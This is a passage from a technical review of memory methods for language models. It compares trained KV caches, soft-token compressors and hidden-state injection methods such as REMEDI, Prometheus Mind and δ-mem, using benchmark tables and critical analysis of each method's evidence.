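Their solution, published in June 2026, was to train the caches together. In a quarter of the training examples, the model had other patients' caches loaded beside the correct one. Gradient descent adjusted all of them, so training can reduce the influence of a cache that disturbs the answer. After this training, accuracy was 79.0% with the correct cache alone and 77.8% with all 20. When only ten caches were trained at a time, accuracy with all 20 fell to 56.4%, so the training has to resemble actual use quite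 closely.

When the correct cache was missing, the jointly trained caches still lowered accuracy to between 27% and 31%, again below the score with no records. This is probably because every training example included the correct cache. The other caches were trained not to interfere with it, but they were never trained to leave the model's behavior unchanged when it was absent. The ordinary requests in *Cartridges++* provide training for that case.

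Shepard traced part of the loss to repeated start-of-text markers. Joining eight separately trained caches lowered accuracy by 26.25 points. Each cache began with its own marker, which normally occurs only once, and removing the extra markers recovered 13.75 points. Hardalov and colleagues left special tokens in place when they joined caches, so some of the collapse they saw may have the same cause.

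Shepard also drew 30% of each cache's training conversations from other documents, and the loss with eight caches was still 22.5 points. Hardalov and colleagues loaded the other caches during training, whereas Shepard only mixed the source material, which may explain why their results appear to conflict.

Training one cache per document worked much better than putting a whole collection into one large cache. On FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, a single cache for 380 reports scored at most 14.1%, while separate caches scored 45.0% with the correct one loaded. How far a document can be compressed depends heavily on its contents, as Hardalov and colleagues found with the correct cache loaded each time:

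| Information supplied | LongHealth | QuALITY | QASPER | FinQA | TechQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| Full text | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Cache, 5 times shorter | 79.9 | 78.5 | 54.9 | 57.9 | 75.6 |
| Cache, 20 times shorter | 78.9 | 77.6 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
| Cache, 100 times shorter | 77.3 | 76.4 | 53.1 | 23.0 | 74.7 |

Hundredfold compression did not lower scores on the technical-support notes in TechQA, but it cut scores on tables of figures by about two thirds, which fits the warning in KBLaM about exact numbers.

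In practice, a search step has to choose the caches. On LongHealth, retrieved caches matched the best text RAG score of 75.4% while occupying 2,673 positions instead of 9,860. On TechQA, text scored slightly higher, at 73.2% against 71.0%, perhaps because the answers often need exact wording. Loading more caches could also lower accuracy, which on FinQA peaked at 52.8% with caches for five retrieved chunks and fell to 50.7% with ten.

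### Building a cache in one pass

Each Cartridge needs its own training run. *Still* (O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues, 2026) replaces these runs with a compressor trained once for each language model. The model first processes a document normally and produces its full cache. At every layer, a small network then uses a fixed number of learned queries to gather information from all the cached keys and values, and writes a shorter set. For a cache of 128 entries, the added networks have about 50 million parameters, roughly 1% of Qwen3-4B's size.

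The software undoes the keys' rotary encoding, compresses them, then reapplies the encoding for their new positions. O'Neill and colleagues trained the networks to make the model with the short cache match the same model with the full cache, using about 120,000 multiple-choice questions on financial, literary, legal and software texts.

The compressor kept more accuracy than the other fast methods at compression ratios from 8 to 200. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, it beat KV-Distill, a trained method that selects original tokens, by 8 to 22 points in 16 of 18 settings. On summaries of legal cases, it preserved 95% of the benefit of having the full text at 8,000 tokens and 59% at 128,000, compared with 88% and 50% for Attention Matching. O'Neill and colleagues didn't compare it with Cartridges, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a separate training run for each document would add.

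Because compression takes only one pass, the model can repeat it as a conversation or document grows. Each new chunk then depends on an already compressed cache, so errors can build up. A compressor trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens scored 51.0% on multiple-choice questions at 32,000 tokens but 1.5% at 128,000, worse than having no text. One trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens still scored 39.2% at 128,000. The model also remained poor at finding exact details after repeated compression.

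O'Neill and colleagues removed training questions that the model could answer without the document. This teaches the compressor to preserve the document's content, but as with the original Cartridges loss, training includes no examples in which the model should ignore the memory. All their benchmark questions are about the compressed text, so it remains untested whether these caches also lead the model to invent quotations when a question is unrelated to that text.

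## Passages compressed into soft tokens

The model takes soft tokens as input and computes their keys and values itself, whereas a trained cache supplies keys and values directly. Soft-token methods usually train one encoder that can compress any passage, so unlike Cartridges, they don't need a separate training run for each document.

Compressing passages into soft tokens goes back to gist tokens, which Mu, Li and Goodman introduced in 2023. *Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding* (Serra Ortega, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that gist tokens worked only for short prompts and required fine-tuning the model that read them. The in-context autoencoder of Ge and colleagues (2024) left the reading model unchanged. A second copy of the model, with a LoRA adapter, compressed up to about 500 tokens into a handful of vectors, which the original model took as input.

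### How a passage becomes a few vectors

Many later compressors follow the same steps:

1. The software adds special compression tokens to the end of the passage, for example 16 of them for a passage of 256 tokens.
2. The encoder, usually a language model with an adapter, processes the whole sequence. The compression tokens come last, so they can attend to every word of the passage.
3. The software keeps the final hidden states at the compression tokens and discards the rest.
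4. A small trained projection often fits these vectors to the reading model's input. The reading model receives them in place of the passage, along with the question as ordinary text.

Feldman and Artzi (2025), in *No Mean Feat*, found that a simpler design works better. Their encoder has no compression tokens and no causal mask, so every position can attend to the entire passage. To compress by a factor of *r*, the software averages the hidden states in each block $S_k$ of *r* neighbouring positions:

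$$z_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i \in S_k} h_i$$

Mean pooling, which averages the representations of groups of tokens, scored 63.9 F1 on reading-comprehension questions at 16-fold compression with Qwen3-8B, compared with 56.2 for ordinary compression tokens. Letting the compression tokens attend to each other in both directions raised their score to 60.3, so this kind of attention probably explains part of mean pooling's advantage.

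### What the encoder learns from

An encoder can be trained to produce vectors from which the reading model can reproduce the passage, continue it, or answer questions about it. Training for reproduction is the most direct way to make the vectors hold the passage's content. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze an encoder, took its final vector for the last token of a 512-token passage, and trained a new decoder to recover the passage from that vector alone. The decoder recovered 5.0% of the tokens when the encoder was a transformer trained to predict the next token, compared with 4.7% for an untrained network and 33.5% for an encoder trained to reproduce its input. Next-token prediction does little to train a transformer to pack a whole passage into one vector, because the transformer can still look back at the earlier positions.

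Most questions don't require the model to reproduce a passage, though. Serra Ortega and colleagues cite earlier work in which training to reproduce text interfered with features the model needed later. They first train their own compressor to help the model continue text, then use distillation, which trains the model's answers from the compressed passage to match its answers from the full text. Replacing distillation with ordinary next-token training on the answers lowered exact matches from 69.0% to 63.2% on the datasets used in training, but only from 49.8% to 49.1% on new ones. Feldman and Artzi train their compressors by distillation alone. Their loss resembles the one for Cartridges, but gradient descent adjusts the encoder instead of the stored vectors.

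Distillation also copies the teacher's mistakes. In *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed*, Guo, Zhang and Ren (2026) therefore distil only on questions that the teacher answers correctly. For the questions it gets wrong, they use reinforcement learning, rewarding any output that contains the right answer.

### How much survives

Feldman and Artzi tested mean pooling on six sets of short passages, averaging 375 tokens, and on documents averaging about 5,000 tokens. The table gives F1 scores.

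| Reading model and material | No text | Full text | 4× | 16× | 128× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, short passages | 23.1 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 63.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, short passages | 9.3 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 47.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, one long document | 10.1 | 43.3 | 39.7 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, several long documents | 21.7 | 49.6 | 45.9 | 41.4 | 36.0 |

With short passages, Qwen3-8B kept 95% of the benefit of having the text at fourfold compression, 80% at sixteenfold and 48% at 128-fold, where an average passage is only three vectors. The reading model had its own adapter and learned to use the vectors during training, so these scores don't show how well an unmodified model could use them.

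Guo and colleagues tested Mistral-7B with five retrieved documents, compressed sixteenfold. The model answered 72.5% of questions correctly from the compressed documents, compared with 76.8% from the full text after the same reinforcement learning. The drop was larger on HotpotQA, from 65.0% to 57.6%. Guo and colleagues report that compressed documents can beat the originals, but that result compares the 72.5% with the 70.5% scored by a full-text model that had received none of the extra training.

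The method may still be worth using, because the compressed version took 13 GPU-hours to train instead of 38. With thirty documents, compression also cut the delay before the first word from 4.8 seconds to 0.2, not counting the time to compress the documents in advance.

### Questions that need the exact words

Average scores can hide large losses on tasks that require copying a phrase exactly. Serra Ortega and colleagues tested their compressor, Boa, on relation extraction, where the model must give the exact words that complete a relation, such as the name of the play on which a film is based. Boa processes the passage with Mamba, a recurrent network whose computation grows linearly with the passage's length. Boa keeps one of every *r* hidden states and converts it into keys and values for each layer of Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers compared Boa with SAC, which gathers the passage's content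 at selected tokens, and Activation Beacon, which compresses the keys and values that the reading model computes.

| Exact matches on relation extraction (%) | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Beacon | 75.3 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| Boa | 61.7 | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| SAC | 68.4 | 46.5 | 38.3 |

The model scored 77.8% with the full text and 9.7% without it. Serra Ortega and colleagues attribute Boa's lower accuracy to its use of Mamba, since recurrent networks are known to copy text less well than transformers. That can't be the whole explanation, because SAC uses a transformer and did worse than Boa at the two higher compression ratios. None of the compressors had been trained on this task, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar material.

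Boa's trained projections can give each layer its own keys and values, whereas a soft token has to hold all its information in one input vector. The researchers also tested a soft-token version of Boa, which supplies the same states as input embeddings. At eightfold compression, this change lowered exact matches from 69.0% to 64.5% on familiar datasets and from 49.8% to 42.9% on new ones.

Compressing a passage into more vectors usually improves a model's answers, but not on every question. In *FlexComp*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained models that can each compress a chunk of 510 tokens into 34, 10 or 1 vectors. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, average scores rose with the number of vectors, but one vector gave a better answer than 34 on about 12% of the questions that the model could answer at some setting. For example, one passage described the filming of *A Hologram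 for the King* in Morocco, Egypt and Germany. When asked where the film was made, the model answered "Morocco" from one vector and "Hollywood" from 34, though Hollywood was not in the passage.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a single vector keeps the gist and drops misleading details. The model could also have learned some of the correct answers in training, such as that Rob Reiner played Mike Stivic in *All in the Family*. Comparing these answers with the ones it gives to the same questions without a passage would help show whether it did.

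### Passages that contradict the model's training

"Hollywood" looks like an example of what *When Less is More* (2026) calls knowledge overwriting, where something the model learned in training replaces a fact in the passage. The study tests this with knowledge conflicts, such as a passage stating that Einstein was born in France instead of Germany.

The researchers trained nine compressors, five based on Qwen3 and four on Llama 3.2, to turn segments of 256 tokens into 64, 16 or 4 soft tokens for the same frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The training used web text and aimed to help that model reproduce each segment and predict the next one.

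The overwriting test used 598 passages from FaithEval and 1,356 from ConflictQA, each containing an altered fact. The reading model reconstructed each passage from its soft tokens, then answered a question about the altered fact. An answer counted as correct if it matched the passage instead of general knowledge.

A second test checked for changes in meaning, such as "Alice hit Bob" becoming "Bob hit Alice". It had about 21,000 questions, most with an exact phrase from the passage as the answer. The table also gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely the reconstruction's word sequences match the original's.

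| Compressor | Overwriting test, 4× | 16× | 64× | Meaning test, 16× | BLEU, 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83% | 82% | 52% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83% | 82% | 56% | 83% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 83% | 62% | 83% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83% | 81% | 61% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 67% | 52% | 66% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 83% | 78% | 53% | 83% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 82% | 62% | 83% | 0.81 |
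| Llama 3.2 11B | 73% | 70% | 57% | 67% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 71% | 65% | 53% | 60% | 0.86 |

At fourfold and sixteenfold compression, the largest compressors followed the passages least, although their reconstructions matched the original wording about as well as the others' or better. BLEU, which measures this overlap in wording, can miss the failure because changing "France" to "Germany" alters only one word in a long passage, even when the question asks about that word. At 64-fold compression, the smallest compressors did about as badly as the largest. BLEU was at most 0.33 at that level, so much of the content was probably lost.

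Size itself may not cause the drop. The two larger Llama compressors are multimodal models with their vision parts removed, so the fall between 3B and 11B coincides with a change in the kind of model. All nine compressors used the same learning rate, which may not suit a 32-billion-parameter model as well as a small one. The researchers also discarded passages that all five Qwen compressors handled well, which probably exaggerates the differences among the Qwen compressors. But the Llama compressors, which were not used in that selection, show a similar pattern.

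Feldman and Artzi found the opposite trend, that larger models keep more of the text's benefit. However, they enlarged the encoder and the reading model together and tested models only up to 8 billion parameters. Overwriting barely changed with size over that range, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The decline started earlier in a test that supplied true passages. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, F1 was 9.1 without the passages and 33.3 with their full text. When the passages were compressed fourfold, F1 was 24.1 with the 0.6B compressor, 16.9 with the 8B one and 14.6 with the 32B one.

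### Errors in compressing and errors in reading

The reading model might wrongly answer "Germany" because the compressor left "France" out of the soft tokens, or because it didn't use that information when it was there. The overwriting test has no uncompressed baseline, so we don't know how often the reading model would have given the wrong answer from the original passage.

The best evidence comes from swapping the reading model, which the researchers did at sixteenfold compression:

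| Compressor | Reading model | FaithEval | ConflictQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 54% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 66% | 81% |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama 8B | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 59% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | Llama 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 63% | 74% |

With the 4B compressor, changing the reading model raised accuracy on ConflictQA from 62% to 94%, so accuracy depends heavily on the reading model. But with the 32B compressor, even the best reading model reached only 74%, less than the 81% that Qwen3-4B reached as both compressor and reader. The 32B compressor must therefore have lost some of the altered facts or stored them in a form that these models couldn't use.

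Compression may omit a fact rather than overwrite it. If the soft tokens contain nothing about Einstein's birthplace, the reading model has to guess, and it will probably guess Germany. Badger's method could help distinguish omission from overwriting by freezing the compressor and training a new decoder to recover the altered fact.

*When Less is More* proposes that larger compressors spread a passage over more directions in the vector space, which leaves room for plausible alternatives to the original fact. The researchers tested this by removing the weakest directions from the 8B compressor's output. Light trimming raised accuracy on ConflictQA from 89% to 91%, but heavier trimming lowered it to 78%. The two-point gain fits the proposal but is weak support for it.

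### ElasticMem: choosing how much of each memory to insert

The compressors above mostly use a fixed ratio, even though one retrieved memory may contain the answer and another nothing useful. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ElasticMem*, published in May, let an agent learn how much of each memory to insert. The system works as follows:

1. A frozen language model processes each stored memory in advance. The software keeps the last 20 hidden states, and the final one also serves as the search key.
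2. When a question arrives, the agent's model generates one extra token. The software compares the hidden state at that token with the stored keys and retrieves the closest memories, 20 of them in the tests on long conversations.
3. A small network compares the retrieved memories and gives each a budget of 0 to 20 hidden states. A budget of zero leaves the memory out.
4. A trained projection turns the selected states into soft tokens, and the model answers.

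Reinforcement learning trains the model's adapter, the budget network and the projection together, using only whether the final answer or action was right.

With Qwen2.5-7B, ElasticMem answered 83% of questions correctly across four memory benchmarks. The best of seven systems that store memories as text scored 43%, but this comparison is lopsided because ElasticMem had trained on each task. Feng and colleagues also trained versions that receive the retrieved memories as text:

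| Version | LoCoMo, questions about long conversations | ALFWorld, simulated household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Text, trained on example answers | 59.9% | 38.0% |
| Text, reinforcement learning | 65.0% | 42.0% |
| Text, reinforcement learning and a larger adapter | 68.2% | 44.9% |
| ElasticMem without the trained projection | 73.9% | 46.0% |
| ElasticMem | 84.1% | 52.9% |

ElasticMem leads the best text version by 16 points on LoCoMo and 8 on ALFWorld. This is still surprising, because the text version receives all the words, while ElasticMem receives at most the last 20 hidden states of each memory. Badger's results suggest that hidden states from a model trained to predict the next token may hold little of the earlier text, although he tested only single vectors from small models.

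Some of the gain may therefore not come from the content of the memories. The prompt lists answer choices for the question-answering benchmarks, so training could teach the model which choices tend to be right. A version with the same training but no memories would test this, but Feng and colleagues don't report one. When they trained ElasticMem on the household tasks instead, it scored 62% on LoCoMo, so 22 points of its usual score depended on training for that benchmark.

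Learned budgets seem to help, since Feng and colleagues found that they worked better than uniform or random ones. But raising the maximum from 20 to 40 states lowered success on the household tasks from 52.9% to 48.2%. For one of these tasks, heating an apple and putting it on a countertop, the network gave a large budget to a memory about cooling an object and placing it on a shelf. The relevant part of the plan is similar, but the large budget doesn't show that the model used the memory. Testing that would require replacing those soft tokens and checking whether the model's actions change.

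## Vectors written directly into hidden states

Software can supply a fact by changing hidden states at an intermediate layer instead of adding soft tokens at the input. This requires a vector that represents the fact. The simplest way to get one is to run the model with and without the fact in the prompt and take the difference between the hidden states.

### Subtracting one run from another

In August 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* tested this on pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might ask for the citizenship of the director of *Lilli's Marriage*, and the other for the citizenship of Jaap Speyer, who directed it. The second prompt saves the model a step by naming the director. The software records the hidden state in layer $\ell$ for both prompts, just after attention, and subtracts:

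$$m^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)}_{\text{named}} - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{unnamed}}$$

It then runs the unnamed prompt again and adds $\tau m^{(\ell)}$ at the same place, where $\tau$ sets the strength. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer. Layer numbers start at zero, and the three models have 12, 32 and 80 layers.

| Model | Questions | Unnamed prompt | Named prompt | Best injection | Layer and strength |
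|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Handwritten | 8.4% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 10, ×1 |
| GPT-2 | From templates | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.09% | 0, ×4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Handwritten | 43.0% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 31, ×1 |
| Llama 3 8B | From templates | 1.3% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 17, ×4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Handwritten | 47.7% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 79, ×1 |
| Llama 3 70B | From templates | 2.9% | 11.2% | 14.6% | 78, ×2 |

On the template questions, injection multiplied the probability of the answer by 6.6 in the 8B model and 5.1 in the 70B model, though that probability stayed below 15%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer and strength using the same questions. Injection barely helped GPT-2 on these questions, but naming the director didn't help it either, so the difference vector contained no useful information.

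At strength 1 in the final layer, the injection restores the named prompt's hidden state, which is why it matched that prompt's output to within half a percent on all three models. The vector therefore copies the result of reading the name, not the fact that Speyer directed the film. By the final layer, the model has already worked out its answer to the citizenship question, so the vector mostly pushes towards "Dutch". It would presumably do the same if added to a question about the director's birthplace. To make the vector, the software has to run the model on the same question with the name supplied, so it could save the answer instead.

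A vector from an earlier layer may hold something closer to "the director is Jaap Speyer", because the model has not yet finished retrieving the citizenship. It also reproduces the named run less completely, since later layers still attend to the rest of the unnamed prompt. At strength 1, the benefit grew steadily towards the final layer. Middle layers did better only at higher strengths, where injection could make the answer more probable than the named prompt did. That extra probability comes from amplifying the difference, which also has a drawback. At strength 4 in the 8B model's final layer, the injection changed the most likely next token in 95% of cases.

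Averaging differences over several prompts might remove what is specific to one question, but the average can be too imprecise to control an answer. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) used an averaged vector to try to change the topic of a haiku. Across eight pairs of topics, no tested strength or choice of layers produced a coherent haiku on the injected topic. The closest output still gave "antibiotic" as its topic but included a line of prose about semiconductors.

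### Two methods from 2023

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* presents the subtraction as a replication of Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, but the original method was different. It needed no second run. It took the name of the missing entity, such as "The Great Barrier Reef", looked up the output-matrix row for each of its tokens, added the rows together and injected the sum after attention in one layer:

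$$a'^{(\ell)} = a^{(\ell)} + \tau \sum_{t \in \text{name}} w_t$$

Here $a^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's attention output and $w_t$ is the output row of token *t*. The injection raised the probability of "Australia" by 189% for the prompt "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of".

Adding the reef's name is a more interesting test than adding the answer, because the model still has to supply the country. Sakarvadia and colleagues got the best results at layers 6 and 7 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, and at layers 8 and 14 of 36 in GPT-2 Large. This fits the idea that later layers use the name to look up the country. However, the output rows for "Reef" and "Australia" may also point in partly similar directions. If so, some of the gain would not require a lookup.

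The largest average gain was 424%, on template questions with GPT-2 Small, but the correct answer's average probability started at only 0.086%, so a gain of that size still leaves it below 0.5%. On 106 handwritten questions, the best gains were 45% and 68%. Common words chosen without regard to the question lowered the answer's probability in most tests, but on the template questions they raised it by 4% to 18% in GPT-2 Large. Part of that model's 204% gain may therefore have had little to do with the right entity.

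Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, trained a way to write a fact onto an entity's own hidden state. Their method, REMEDI, first has the model read a description such as "plays the oboe" and averages its hidden states into a vector $h_{\text{attr}}$. It then changes the hidden state at the last token of a name:

$$h'_{\text{entity}} = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

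Training adjusts *W* and *b* until the model continues the sentence in line with the description. For example, after this edit to "John", the model should continue "John went to work at" with "the concert hall". A second part of the loss penalises changes to the predictions between the name and the answer. When the new fact contradicts an old one, a third part lowers the probability of the old answer.

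REMEDI also produces its vector by having the model read text, but the model reads the fact without seeing the question, so the vector can't just be a saved answer. Later tokens can attend to the edited name and use it in different ways.

In one test, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had to choose a person's occupation from 28 options. It was right 5% of the time when the prompt gave only the person's first name, and 55% when the prompt included a sentence from their biography. REMEDI raised these figures to 66% and 71%. A second test used false facts, such as that Megan Rapinoe plays tennis. The edited model preferred the false answer to the true one in 98.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% when the false fact was in the prompt instead.

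Injection's apparent advantage over text in these figures may come partly from training. Hernandez and colleagues trained REMEDI on 5,000 examples for each test, while the model that read the text had no such training. A fairer baseline would train an adapter to use the sentence in the prompt. The edits also changed more than the intended fact. After an edit that made Leonhard Euler's field opera, GPT-J wrote that he was born in Venice and studied in Rome. This suggests that later layers drew on the injected fact, since nobody had supplied Venice as his birthplace. It also shows that an edit can erase true facts about the same person.

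### How four attempts at Prometheus Mind failed

Wind wanted to add memory to Qwen3-4B without changing its weights. Before the version that worked, he tried four ways of getting a stored fact into the model:

1. He averaged the embeddings of the fact's parts and added the result to the hidden states. The signal was too diluted, and the output did not change.
2. He trained a network to convert the fact's embeddings into hidden states. The training converged, but again the output did not change.
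3. He replaced hidden states at layer 35 with the fact's embeddings. The model repeated one word over and over ("Mark Mark Mark Mark").
4. He trained the injection from the final answer backwards. It scored 100% on the training facts and 0% on new ones.

Wind's explanation is that a frozen model has learned to process its own hidden states, so it either ignores vectors outside their usual range or becomes unstable. This may be right for the first three failures. The fourth seems more like ordinary overfitting, because the injector did affect the output on facts it had seen.

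His appendix reports other early experiments in which adding memory embeddings to the hidden states gave 91% accuracy at layer 30 and 62% at layer 35, where the model again repeated itself. Direct addition therefore worked in some form, and the first failure may have come from details such as the layer or the scale.

### The answer token's output row

The version that worked stores no sentence. When the software has found the answer, for example "doctor", it takes the output-matrix row for that token, $w_a$, and stretches it to the length of the current hidden state:

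$$v = \alpha\, \|h\|\, \frac{w_a}{\|w_a\|}$$

The system inserts this value at layer 35 of 36 for the first token of the reply, and a small trained network supplies the key.

The output formula shows why this works. Suppose that the injection reaches the hidden state as $gv$, where *g* is its attention share, and ignore what little computation remains. The score of token *t* becomes

$$w_t \cdot (h + gv) = w_t \cdot h + g\alpha\, \|h\|\, \frac{w_t \cdot w_a}{\|w_a\|}$$

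The last term for "doctor" is $g\alpha\,\|h\|\,\|w_a\|$, which is positive whenever $\alpha$ is. The term is zero for a token whose row is at right angles to that of "doctor". A related word such as "physician" would probably get part of the increase.

The stretching matters because hidden states are much longer than output rows (about 700 versus about 1 in Wind's measurements). Before applying the output matrix, the model rescales the final hidden state to a length of roughly $\sqrt{2560} \approx 51$, if we ignore the learned scaling of each dimension. With $g\alpha = 0.1$, the injection then raises the score of "doctor" by about 5, which multiplies its odds against an unrelated token by about 150. Without the stretching, the same $g\alpha$ would raise the score by less than 0.01.

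However, Wind doesn't explain how an output row can serve as an attention value. An output row in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers, but each attention head's value has only 128. An ordinary value also goes through another matrix before it joins the hidden state, and that matrix would generally change the output row's direction. The most likely explanation is that the software uses the key to decide how strongly to add the row, then adds it at full width after combining the heads' outputs. Attention would then control how much of the memory gets in, but the content would be added directly as a vector. The memory also might not take attention away from the prompt, depending on whether the software includes the new key when it normalises the weights.

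Wind credits attention for raising accuracy at layer 35 from 62% to nearly 100%. But he had also switched from embeddings to output rows and limited the injection to the first token, and he reports no test that separates the effects of these changes. The limit on the first token could easily explain much of the gain, because a vector that always points towards "Mark" keeps raising the score of "Mark" even after the model has written it. When a sentence is in the prompt instead, the model's queries change as it writes, so its attention heads can attend to the next word.

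The same limit makes the sample conversation puzzling. If the injection makes "doctor" more likely as the first token, the reply should begin with "doctor", but the sample reply is "Mark is a doctor." Something else, perhaps a template, must have supplied the first three words. The method also can't yet inject an answer of several tokens, such as "New York".

### What the Prometheus Mind results measure

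Wind tested the system on 132 cases of his own, in which it had to extract facts from a message and later find the answer to a question. It succeeded on 94.4% of the 54 clean cases (95% confidence interval 85% to 98%), 45.2% of the 42 medium ones and 19.4% of the 36 hard ones, or 57.6% overall. It failed every case with several subjects or several objects in one sentence.

Most of this has little to do with injection. The system correctly classified the relation in a sentence, such as "profession" or "spouse", only 47.3% of the time, and Wind attributes 64 of 72 extraction errors to this step. If the store holds the wrong fact, even a perfect injection method would give the wrong answer. A RAG system that saved the original sentence would not need to classify the relation.

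In a much smaller test that bears directly on injection, the model gave the right answer for 7 of 8 held-out facts when the values were output rows, and for 0 of 8 when a network trained on 68 facts produced the values. This gap is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few facts, but the success rate with output rows is uncertain, with an interval of about 53% to 98%.

Wind found that a learned value encoder trained on 68 facts failed to generalise. His conclusion that such encoders fail in general is too broad, because KBLaM, which learned its values from far more facts, did generalise to new synthetic ones. An output row needs no such training because it already points towards a particular word, but for the same reason it can do little except make the model produce that word.

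The injection point bears on Wind's claim that the model "thinks with" its memory, because at most one layer remains after it, and none if layer 35 is the last of 36 counted from zero. Small classifiers and ordinary Python code do the reasoning over stored facts. To answer "Where does my husband work?", they look up the user's husband, find Mark, and then look for Mark's city. This happens before anything enters the model, so Qwen3-4B never has to connect "my husband" with "Mark" to find the stored answer.

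By this measure, the model does less with the memory than it would with a retrieved sentence, which it would have to search and connect to the question on its own. Wind doesn't include a RAG baseline or claim that the system beats other memory systems on standard tests. His results show that one can insert a known answer into a frozen model's output, which is useful, but the claim about thinking goes well beyond them.

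### A memory that the hidden state can query

An output row is the same whatever the model is doing when it arrives. Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *δ-mem*, published in May, let the model's current hidden state determine what comes out of the memory. The memory is a small matrix *S*, usually 8 by 8. At each token, the system does the following:

1. **Read.** A trained matrix turns the hidden state into a query of eight numbers, $q^m$. Multiplying it by the memory gives $r = S q^m$.
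2. **Correct.** Two more trained matrices turn *r* into corrections. One changes the attention query before the model compares it with the prompt's keys, and the other changes the attention output.
3. **Write.** Further trained matrices produce a key *k* and a value *v* from the same hidden state. The system checks what the memory already returns for that key and writes the error:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \lambda S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^{\top}$$

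$\lambda$ controls how much old content stays, and $\beta$ controls how strongly new content enters. In the actual system, each is a set of eight numbers, so each row of the matrix can fade at its own rate.

δ-mem corrects the query, so it can change which prompt token a head attends to most. Prefixes and cached text can't do this within one layer. The memory can therefore affect how the model reads the prompt as well as add content. Jeong also uses the hidden state to query a matrix, but adds the result as extra keys and values, which compete with the prompt for attention as a prefix would.

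Because its keys have eight numbers each, the matrix can store at most eight independent associations before new ones interfere with old ones. The formulas appear to describe one matrix per layer, which would make 2,304 numbers in a 36-layer model, too few to store a long conversation word for word.

Lei and colleagues trained the added matrices, which have 4.87 million parameters, on 2,219 questions about research papers. They then tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HotpotQA, LoCoMo, and MemoryAgentBench, which covers several memory skills.

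| System | HotpotQA | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without added memory | 42.4 | 40.8 | 29.5 |
| RAG with keyword search | 40.4 | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| LoRA adapter (Context2LoRA) | 37.9 | 48.1 | 32.5 |
| δ-mem, one matrix | 49.4 | 46.5 | 36.5 |
| δ-mem, four matrices | 46.9 | 49.1 | 38.9 |

δ-mem beat RAG on all three, but so did the model without any added memory. That model must have had the source text in its prompt, because its HotpotQA score without the text was 0.08%. The RAG baseline is therefore a low bar, and the main results show what δ-mem adds to text, not how well it replaces text.

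When Lei and colleagues removed the text and left only the matrix, δ-mem raised the HotpotQA score from 0.08% to 6.48%, about 15% of the benefit of having the text. On LoCoMo, it raised the score from 3.5% to 8.1%, about 12% of the benefit of having the text.

Even the 6.48% score probably overstates how much the matrix stores. On "bridge" questions, which require finding one fact through another, the score was 3.97%. These make up about four fifths of the test, so the score on the rest, which are comparison questions, must have been around 16%. Comparison questions often name both possible answers or ask for a yes or no, so a model trained to give short answers can guess many of them correctly.

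Training may also explain part of the gain when the text is present. On HotpotQA, δ-mem raised the score of SmolLM3-3B, a weaker model, from 1.7% to between 25% and 32%, but a LoRA adapter raised it to 30%, so most of the improvement could come from learning how to phrase an answer. Lei and colleagues don't report running the trained system with an empty matrix or one from somebody else's conversation, either of which would help test this.

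The gains also varied by skill. The largest gain on MemoryAgentBench was in learning from examples given during the conversation, where a version that writes once per message raised the score from 26.1 to 50.5. The same version lowered the score for understanding long texts from 47.1 to 43.0. Jingdi Lei told VentureBeat that RAG is better for exact recall, citation and auditing, and that δ-mem suits behaviour that has to adapt continuously, such as following a user's working style. That view seems consistent with these scores.

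### What depth allows

If the model needs an injected fact to look up another one, the fact must be injected early enough to leave layers for the lookup. An answer that needs no further lookup can be injected near the last layers, as "doctor" is in Prometheus Mind. "The Great Barrier Reef" had to be injected earlier because the model still had to connect the reef to Australia.

The position of the injection also matters. REMEDI edits the hidden state at the name, so every later token can attend to the edited state in the layers above. A vector added only at the last token can affect the answer only through that token's remaining layers.

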